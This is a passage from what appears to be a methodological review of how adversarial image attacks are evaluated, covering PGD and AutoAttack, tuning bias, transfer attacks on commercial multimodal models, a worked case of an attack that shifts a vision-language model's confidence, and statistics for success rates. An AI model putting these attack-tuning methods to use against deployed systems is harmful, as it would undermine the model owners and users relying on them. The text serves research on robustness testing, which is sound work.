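An image counts as a success if any of the four attacks fools the model. APGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls, and it adapts this schedule to the number of steps available. In the 2020 tests, it generally reached a higher attack loss and lower model accuracy than PGD with any of several fixed step sizes.

The choice between PGD and AutoAttack can substantially change a network's measured robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained on attacked images with a fast method. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, so using PGD alone would have overestimated its robustness by almost nine points.

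There is less evidence on how much AutoAttack misses. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) ran a longer version that adds further attacks. On the one model tested, this raised attack success by only 0.08% and took more than five times the compute. More attacks of the same kind would apparently add little there, but that doesn't show how close standard AutoAttack comes to the true worst case. *HO-FMN* doesn't show this either, because it compares FMN only with APGD, arguing that comparing one attack with AutoAttack's four would be uneven. A more useful test would add tuned FMN to AutoAttack and count the images on which only FMN succeeds.

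Another limit of fixed settings is that a defence may interfere with all four of AutoAttack's attacks in a way their designers didn't foresee. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. But Carlini and colleagues, whose checklist that paper summarises, also ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence and which AutoAttack doesn't replace. AutoAttack also tests only one budget per run, so the 2026 paper repeats it at several budgets on 1,024 images.

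### Testing a model or testing an attack?

The choice of hyperparameters depends on whether the evaluation is meant to measure the model or the attack. To bound a model's robustness, an evaluator should run many configurations and count the attack as successful on an image if any of them works. A successful adversarial image proves that the model fails on that image, however the evaluator found it. Tuning on the test images does no harm here, because each new success brings the estimate closer to the model's true robustness. If the model's outputs are random, however, repeated attempts can succeed by luck.

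Testing a defence with only one attack can badly overstate its strength. Zhao and colleagues tested two defences that clean an image before classifying it. NRP does this with a trained network, while DiffPure adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. PI, a relative of the momentum attack MI, succeeded on 93.3% of images against NRP but 20.4% against DiffPure. RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, succeeded on 21.0% against NRP and 69.4% against DiffPure. An evaluator using only PI would have thought DiffPure fairly strong, and one using only RFA would have thought the same of NRP.

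Keeping the best result for each image across configurations exaggerates what an attack can do in a single run. Suppose an attack has five configurations that each succeed on 40% of images, independently. The chance that all five fail on an image is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so at least one succeeds on about 92% of images.

The 92% is the right figure for evaluating the model, whose accuracy under attack on those images is at most 8%. It is also a fair figure for an attack that makes up to five runs and checks the model's answer after each, provided the report counts all five runs as part of the attack. It is wrong for a single run of A, which succeeds on 40% of images. Suppose a rival attack, B, succeeds on 50% in one run. B looks far weaker than A if its 50% is compared with A's 92%, but five independent runs of B would succeed on 97%.

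Real configurations are seldom independent, because they all tend to fail on images that need a large change. If all five succeeded on exactly the same images, the combined rate would still be 40%.

A researcher who claims that a single configuration is strong should choose it on one set of images and measure it on another, as *HO-FMN* does when it tunes each combination. Otherwise the chosen configuration will look better than it is. Suppose ten configurations all have a true success rate of 50%, and the researcher tests each on 1,000 different images. The standard error of each measured rate is about 1.6 percentage points, and the highest of the ten rates will on average be about 2.4 points too high. With 100 images each, it will be almost 8 points too high. Testing all ten on the same images reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

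### What a transfer attacker can know

A white-box attacker can try several configurations and check which one worked, but a transfer attacker has to choose one without seeing the target's answers. In the five-configuration example, the transfer attacker would succeed 40% of the time, even though an evaluator who knew the target's answers could count a 92% success rate. Sending all five images to the target would raise the success rate, but it would no longer be a pure transfer attack, and the target's owner would have more chances to notice it.

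An attacker who can't see the target model can tune hyperparameters on other models. The attacker uses one model as the surrogate and several others as stand-ins for the target, then chooses the configuration that transfers best to the stand-ins. Tuning against the target on separate images would still require access to the target.

Suppose configuration P succeeds on 60% of images against the stand-ins and 35% against the real target, while Q succeeds on 55% and 45%. An attacker who can test only on the stand-ins will choose P and succeed on 35% of images against the target. A paper that chose between P and Q by their success on the target would report 45%, even though the attacker could not have known to choose Q.

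Researchers often choose settings this way in published transfer studies. Zhao and colleagues used curves of success on target models to choose ten steps for momentum attacks, 50 for other iterative attacks, and five copies per step for attacks like DI. The bias is probably small because they chose one value for each category of attacks, and the patterns behind the choices recurred with other surrogates, so an attacker could have found similar values using local models.

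*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports a sweep over step counts, including its default of 300, measured on the three commercial models it targets with 100 image pairs. To run that sweep, a real attacker would have to send several hundred attacked images to the models.

### Choosing a weight on the evaluation images

Dai and colleagues chose a separate λ̄, the weight on their distortion penalty, for each of seven attacks, with values from 0.25 to 3.9. They chose these values using the same 1,000 images as in their main results.

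They say they picked the values that maximised image quality, which a transfer attacker can measure without access to the target. But quality can't have been the only criterion. When they varied λ̄ for MI, the perturbation shrank sharply above 3.0, so quality alone would have favoured a weight near 5.0, the top of the range, rather than the 2.4 they used. They presumably rejected larger values because the attack succeeded less often, and their success rate is an average that includes seven target models.

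This selection matters more for small results than for large ones. It can hardly explain the 31% drop in LPIPS for MI, but the gains in attack success are more doubtful. Dai and colleagues report that success rose for six of the seven attacks, but four of those gains were under half a percentage point. For MDCSMI, the rate went from 46.66% to 46.85%, or about 15 more successes among 8,000 combinations of image and model. A slightly different λ̄ could have reversed that gain. The data give stronger support to the claim that the penalty preserves success than to the claim that it increases it.

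Dai and colleagues kept the weights they had chosen with ResNet-50 when they used a vision transformer as the surrogate, so the smaller LPIPS gains with the transformer better indicate what a user would get without retuning. However, the change of surrogate may account for much of the difference. It would be cleaner to choose λ̄ on 200 of the images and some of the target models, then report results on the other 800 images and the remaining models.

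### Has the attack run for long enough?

The usual check for a white-box attack is to double the number of steps, as mentioned in the first section. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports a good result, in which accuracy and attack loss both level off smoothly as PGD takes more steps, at a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255.

An attack can pass this check and still be weak. In the 2020 AutoAttack tests, PGD with a fixed step size levelled off quickly, while APGD kept improving. The attack described earlier that alternated between 0 and 8 levels would also pass, because extra steps would never change its result. The evaluator should therefore also vary the step size, for example by halving it while doubling the number of steps.

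The check also needs enough images. In the frequency-domain attack's sweep, runs of 50 or 100 steps were clearly too short. Going from 300 to 500 steps raised the success rate by only 2.3 points, or about seven more successes in 300 attempts. The attack may have converged by then, as the paper concludes, but 300 attempts are too few to rule out a further gain of several points.

Many transfer attacks succeed less often on the target if they run for too many steps. Zhao and colleagues found that three momentum attacks (MI, NI and PI) converged within ten steps and could then get worse. They saw the same pattern with other surrogates, and when the targets were a vision transformer and PubDef, a defence against transfer attacks. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that learns its training data too closely. Once an image fools the surrogate, further steps may mostly exploit weaknesses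 that only the surrogate has.

Other kinds of transfer attack were still improving after ten steps, so Zhao and colleagues gave them 50. Running every attack for ten steps would therefore favour the momentum attacks, while running them all for 50 would put the momentum attacks at a disadvantage. The attack's goal matters too. When the goal was a particular wrong label, PI's success rate eventually reached 9.4% on average, while MI and NI stayed below 3% and still showed signs of overfitting.

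Overfitting also makes it harder to compare attacks at equal computation. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) proposes a method that needs more computation than plain PGD, so the paper also runs PGD for 40 steps to check whether the extra computation explains the method's advantage. PGD's transfer success falls, while the new method gains 41.45% with comparable computation. Extra steps alone therefore don't explain the gain. But extra steps are a poor use of computation in a transfer attack, so a stronger baseline would instead average gradients over more altered copies of the image, as DI did with 20 copies.

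A transfer attacker can choose the number of steps by plotting success against steps on the stand-in models and stopping near the peak. An evaluator who wants to know what the attack would achieve in practice should use that number, even if success on the target peaks at a different one.

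## What should a report show before an attack is called strong?

Researchers who call an attack strong may mean that it breaks a particular model, beats an older attack, leaves cleaner images, works without careful tuning or transfers to other models. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another. For example, a white-box success rate of 100% at 8/255 supports the claim that an attack breaks the model, but not that it transfers or that its images look clean.

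| Claim | What to vary | What to compare | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Breaks this model at ε" | Number of steps and step size at ε, and smaller budgets | The model's errors on clean images and under random noise of the same size | Errors are no more common than under noise, or the saved images exceed ε |
| "Stronger than attack B" | Budget, for both attacks, with equal tuning and computation | Success on the same images at each budget | B does as well or better somewhere in the claimed range |
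| "Less visible than attack B" | Each attack's budget or weight, until the success rates match | Quality on a metric neither attack optimises, and viewers' judgements | B's images score as well, or viewers notice them no more often |
| "Insensitive to its weights" | Each weight, from zero to a value where the attack fails, at two or more budgets | The largest change in success and in quality, against a tolerance set in advance | A change above the tolerance within the claimed range |
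| "Transfers" | Budget, surrogate and target | The targets' errors on clean images and under random noise of the same size | Success is no higher than under noise on a target or budget that the claim covers |

A report should give the range of settings over which each claim holds. If a paper says only that attack A is stronger than attack B, a reader can't tell whether a win for B at a perturbation budget of 4/255 contradicts it.

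Comparing claims across papers is harder still, because papers often use different measures. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that some report the success rate at a fixed budget and others the median perturbation. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60% of images at 8/255, and attack B needs a median perturbation of 5/255. A's median is then at most 8/255, and B's success rate at 8/255 is at least 50%. Either attack could be stronger, and only their curves of success rate against budget would show which.

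### When does an attack transfer?

Of the five claims, "transfers" depends most on the test conditions. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on 500 images that every model had labelled correctly. The table shows results for PGD and three attacks designed to transfer. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, and each figure is an average over three other networks.

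| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

OPS has the best average in all three columns, but its success falls from 71.9% to 14.3% when the budget is cut to a quarter. OPS still fooled the surrogate on 96.4% of images at 4/255, so the optimiser did not cause the drop.

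The choice of surrogate matters even more. Replacing PGD's surrogate with an adversarially trained Swin-B raised the attack's average success at 16/255 from 6.2% to 78.5%, above OPS's 71.9%. A comparison of two transfer attacks therefore has to use the same surrogate for both, and preferably repeat the test with a second surrogate.

Wang and colleagues argue that success at 16/255 may come from distortion that would harm any model, rather than from weaknesses the models share. Their own PGD result is evidence against the simplest version of this argument, since PGD with the ResNet-50 surrogate fooled the other networks on only 6.2% of images at the same budget. But PGD seldom uses its whole budget, and the smooth patterns that come from an adversarially trained surrogate may do more damage. A useful control would be to add each finished perturbation to a different photograph. If it worked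 equally well there, the attack's success would depend on the pattern, not the image it was made for.

Attacks don't always transfer between models with similar architectures. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in 0.4% of cases, and the rate in the other direction was 5.6%. A report should therefore include the training method and architecture of both the surrogate and the target.

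A low transfer rate can also mean that the target resists all attacks, so Wang and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. For example, 13.6% of PGD images made on a robust Swin-B at 4/255 fooled a robust ViT-B, while a white-box attack on that ViT-B succeeded on only 42.0%. The transfer attack therefore succeeded about a third as often as the white-box attack.

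### A minimum report

The table below lists what a reader needs to check a claim that an attack is strong. The entries describe an invented white-box attack with both a perturbation budget and a loss weight.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Untargeted, with full access to a named ResNet-50 checkpoint |
| Budget and reason | L∞ norm of at most 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, the limit that the defence claims to withstand |
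| Images counted | 1,000 test images, of which the model labels 800 correctly; all rates are out of these 800 |
| Settings and scales | 100 steps of ε/8 from one random start; c = 1, multiplying a logit margin; distortion is the sum of squared changes on the 0–1 scale |
| Ranges swept | ε = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32/255; c = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 |
| Choice of operating point | ε fixed in advance; smallest c within one point of the best success rate, chosen on 200 separate images |
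| Realised size | Mean L∞ norm and mean L2 norm, measured on the saved files |
| Results | Success rate, LPIPS and SSIM at all 30 settings |
| Failures | 120 of 800 images; quality given for all images and for successes alone |
| Compute | 2 GPU-hours for the final run and 12 for the sweep |
| Code | Attack code, model weights, list of images and one command that reproduces the main result |

Carlini and colleagues define a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The budget is one of the capabilities, and a report should justify it. For an attack on a published defence, the best justification is usually that the defence's designers chose the same limit. Their example is a defence meant to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5. Adversarial images whose changes have an L∞ norm below 0.1 would be worth publishing, but they wouldn't disprove that defence's claim. On a 32×32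 colour image, changing all 3,072 values by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of about 5.5, far above the 1.5 limit. If an attack has no limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting its distortion instead of its success rate, because the success rate can always reach 100%.

The order of the work affects how much a reader can trust the operating point. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* lists caps on the largest pixel change, runs the attack at each one, and selects a cap by how much of the uncapped attack's success it retains. It measures perceptual distance (LPIPS) and runs its other controls after that, without revising the cap, so a favorable LPIPS can't have influenced the choice. Choosing the cap on separate images, as in the example entry, also avoids inflating the success rate.

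Releasing code saves other researchers a lot of work. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that examined nine defences in 2018 spent five times as long re-implementing them as testing them. Readers can also check the code for details that the paper leaves unclear, such as whether the distortion term is a sum or a mean.

Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow their 2019 checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item. Likewise, an attack can be reported completely and still be weak.

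### A worked case

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, from August 2026, meets most of this standard. Its attack changes a model's confidence in its answer to a question about an image without changing the answer. A system that accepts only confident answers could then accept wrong ones and reject right ones.

The researchers measured the damage with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They tested seven confidence scores on each of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images and never above 0.09 under attack.

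One paper lists every setting with the values tried, the value used and the reason for choosing it. The budgets tried were 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, and the step counts were 5, 15, 30 and 60. The main results use 15 steps and a budget of 8/255, which was chosen because it is standard, not because it produced the largest effect.

The study also reports the realised perturbation. None of the 120,000 attacked images exceeded the budget, and 6.1% were identical to the clean image once saved with whole pixel levels. The mean sizes exclude these unchanged images, but the study reports how much including them would lower each mean, always less than one level.

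The results include failed attacks. If the attack found no change that moved the confidence score in the harmful direction, the image was counted with its clean score. The results exclude only the 41 of 12,000 items on which the model's answer changed.

As mentioned in the first section, the researchers compared the attack's LPIPS with that of two ordinary edits. The SSIM scores reveal a weakness in one of these yardsticks:

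| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Saving again as a near-lossless JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The crop is the less useful of the two edits. Cropping and resizing moves edges slightly, which people hardly notice but which worsens the scores on both metrics, as the crop's low SSIM shows. An attack could therefore match the crop on LPIPS and still be much easier to see. Stronger JPEG compression would be a better comparison because it adds visible errors without moving anything. The researchers could find the JPEG quality setting at which LPIPS reaches 0.067 and show readers the compressed image.

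Averages also hide the worst images, and here the highest LPIPS was 0.385. The researchers make no claim of invisibility.

The study's main omission is a curve showing how attack success changes with perturbation budget. For budgets of 2, 4 and 16/255, it reports only that the attack pushed the model's internal state in the expected direction in every case, not how much AUROC fell or how the images looked. The median AUROC at 8/255 is already close to zero, so a smaller budget might lower AUROC nearly as much with cleaner images.

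The researchers also used only one starting point per attack, kept the step size at a quarter of the budget, ran no viewer study and did not report GPU-hours. A single start and an untested step size can only weaken an attack, so they don't undermine the finding that the attack works. They matter more where a confidence score seemed to withstand the attack, because a better search might have succeeded there too.

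### How certain is a success rate?

A success rate measured on a sample of images differs somewhat from the rate on all the images the sample represents. For a measured rate p on n images, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a rate of 44%, this is about ±10 percentage points with 100 images, ±3 with 1,000 and ±1.4 with 5,000.

Zhao and colleagues tested each attack on only 100 images against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. PGD succeeded on 55% of them and MI on 61%, a gap that could easily be chance. GAPF's 94% is clearly higher than either. The team concludes that generator-based attacks work best on this service. The results support this well for GAPF, but another generator-based attack, GAP, beat the best attack of any other type by only one point, 80% to 79%.

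At a 100% success rate, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. If an attack succeeds on all 1,000 images, the true rate could still be as low as 99.7%. With 100 images, it could be as low as 97%.

Two attacks tested on the same images can be compared much more precisely, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose A succeeds on 440 of 1,000 images and B on 470:

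| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 420 | 20 |
| A fails | 50 | 510 |

If the two attacks had used separate samples of 1,000 images, the 95% interval for B's lead would be 3 ± 4.4 points, which includes zero. Because both used the same images, the interval is 3 ± 1.6 points. Under McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, chance alone would split the 70 disagreements at least as unevenly as 50 to 20 less than once in 1,000 times.

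Pairing helps less when the attacks succeed on different images. If A alone succeeded on 180 images and B alone on 210, the interval would be 3 ± 3.9 points, and B's lead could be due to chance. Reporting all four counts lets readers do this calculation.

Testing several models on the same images adds less information than the same number of independent tests, because an image that fools one model is more likely to fool another. Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 1,000 images, which gives 8,000 outcomes. At a rate of 44%, the interval would be ±1.1 points if those outcomes were independent and ±3.1 if the eight models always agreed. The true width is probably between the two. An evaluator can estimate it by bootstrapping, which means resampling the images with replacement thousands of times, keeping each image's eight outcomes together, and recalculating the average each time.

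*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* uses 10,000 such draws for its intervals. Only one of its 84 attacked AUROCs was above 0.5, at 0.520 with an interval of 0.483 to 0.557, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish it from chance.

Repeating an attack on the same images measures only the randomness of the attack itself. In Zhao and colleagues' five repeats, the standard deviation was zero for most attacks and at most 1.3 points for the rest. An attack with identical repeats still has a sampling error of about ±3 points on 1,000 images if its success rate is near 44%. Generator-based attacks also gave identical results, presumably because each repeat used the same trained generator. Retraining the generator from a new random start could change the success rate.

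Zhao and colleagues report that none of the 23 original papers included statistical analysis, so readers of those papers have little basis for deciding whether a lead of one or two points is real.

### Do sweeps cost too much?

The invented attack has six budgets and five weights, so a full grid takes 30 runs. With 100 steps on each of 1,000 images, the grid requires 3 million gradient computations, compared with 100,000 for a single run. That may be too much computation for a large model, but getting most of the information takes far less.

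**A coarser grid takes fewer runs.** Varying the budget at the default weight and the weight at the default budget takes 6 + 5 − 1 = 10 runs. Adding the grid's four corners brings the total to 14 and gives some chance of noticing if the best weight depends on the budget.

**The sweep can use fewer images.** On 200 images each, those 14 runs take as much compute as 2.8 full runs. Each success rate is then uncertain by up to about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to show where the attack starts to work and where it fails, but not to rank settings with similar success rates. Confirming three settings on 1,000 fresh images brings the total to 5.8 full runs, less than a fifth of the original 30.

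**To bound a model's robustness, an evaluator can skip images that the model already mislabels.** The evaluator starts at the smallest budget and, at each larger one, attacks only the images that the model has labeled correctly so far. If the success rates at six budgets are 10%, 30%, 60%, 85%, 97% and 100%, the evaluator attacks 100%, 90%, 70%, 40%, 15% and 3% of the images, or about 3.2 full runs in total instead of six. This shortcut doesn't suit a test of the attack itself, because it hides any drop in success at larger budgets and leaves gaps in the quality data.

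**A minimum-norm attack reduces the number of runs.** One run gives the success rate at every budget, so testing five values of another setting takes five runs instead of the 30 needed to test six budgets separately. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several minimum-norm attacks into sets for three levels of computation, so users can choose between speed and precision. On most of the models tested, these sets did at least as well as AutoAttack at every level, and their lead generally grew with more computation. The sets measure a model's robustness and provide a strong baseline, but a new fixed-budget attack still needs its own runs to produce its success curve.

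Even six runs may cost too much when each image requires a paid call to a commercial model. The researcher can then make a narrower claim, since one carefully checked run at 8/255 can show that an attack breaks a model at that budget. Claiming that the attack is insensitive to its loss weights still requires a sweep of those weights.
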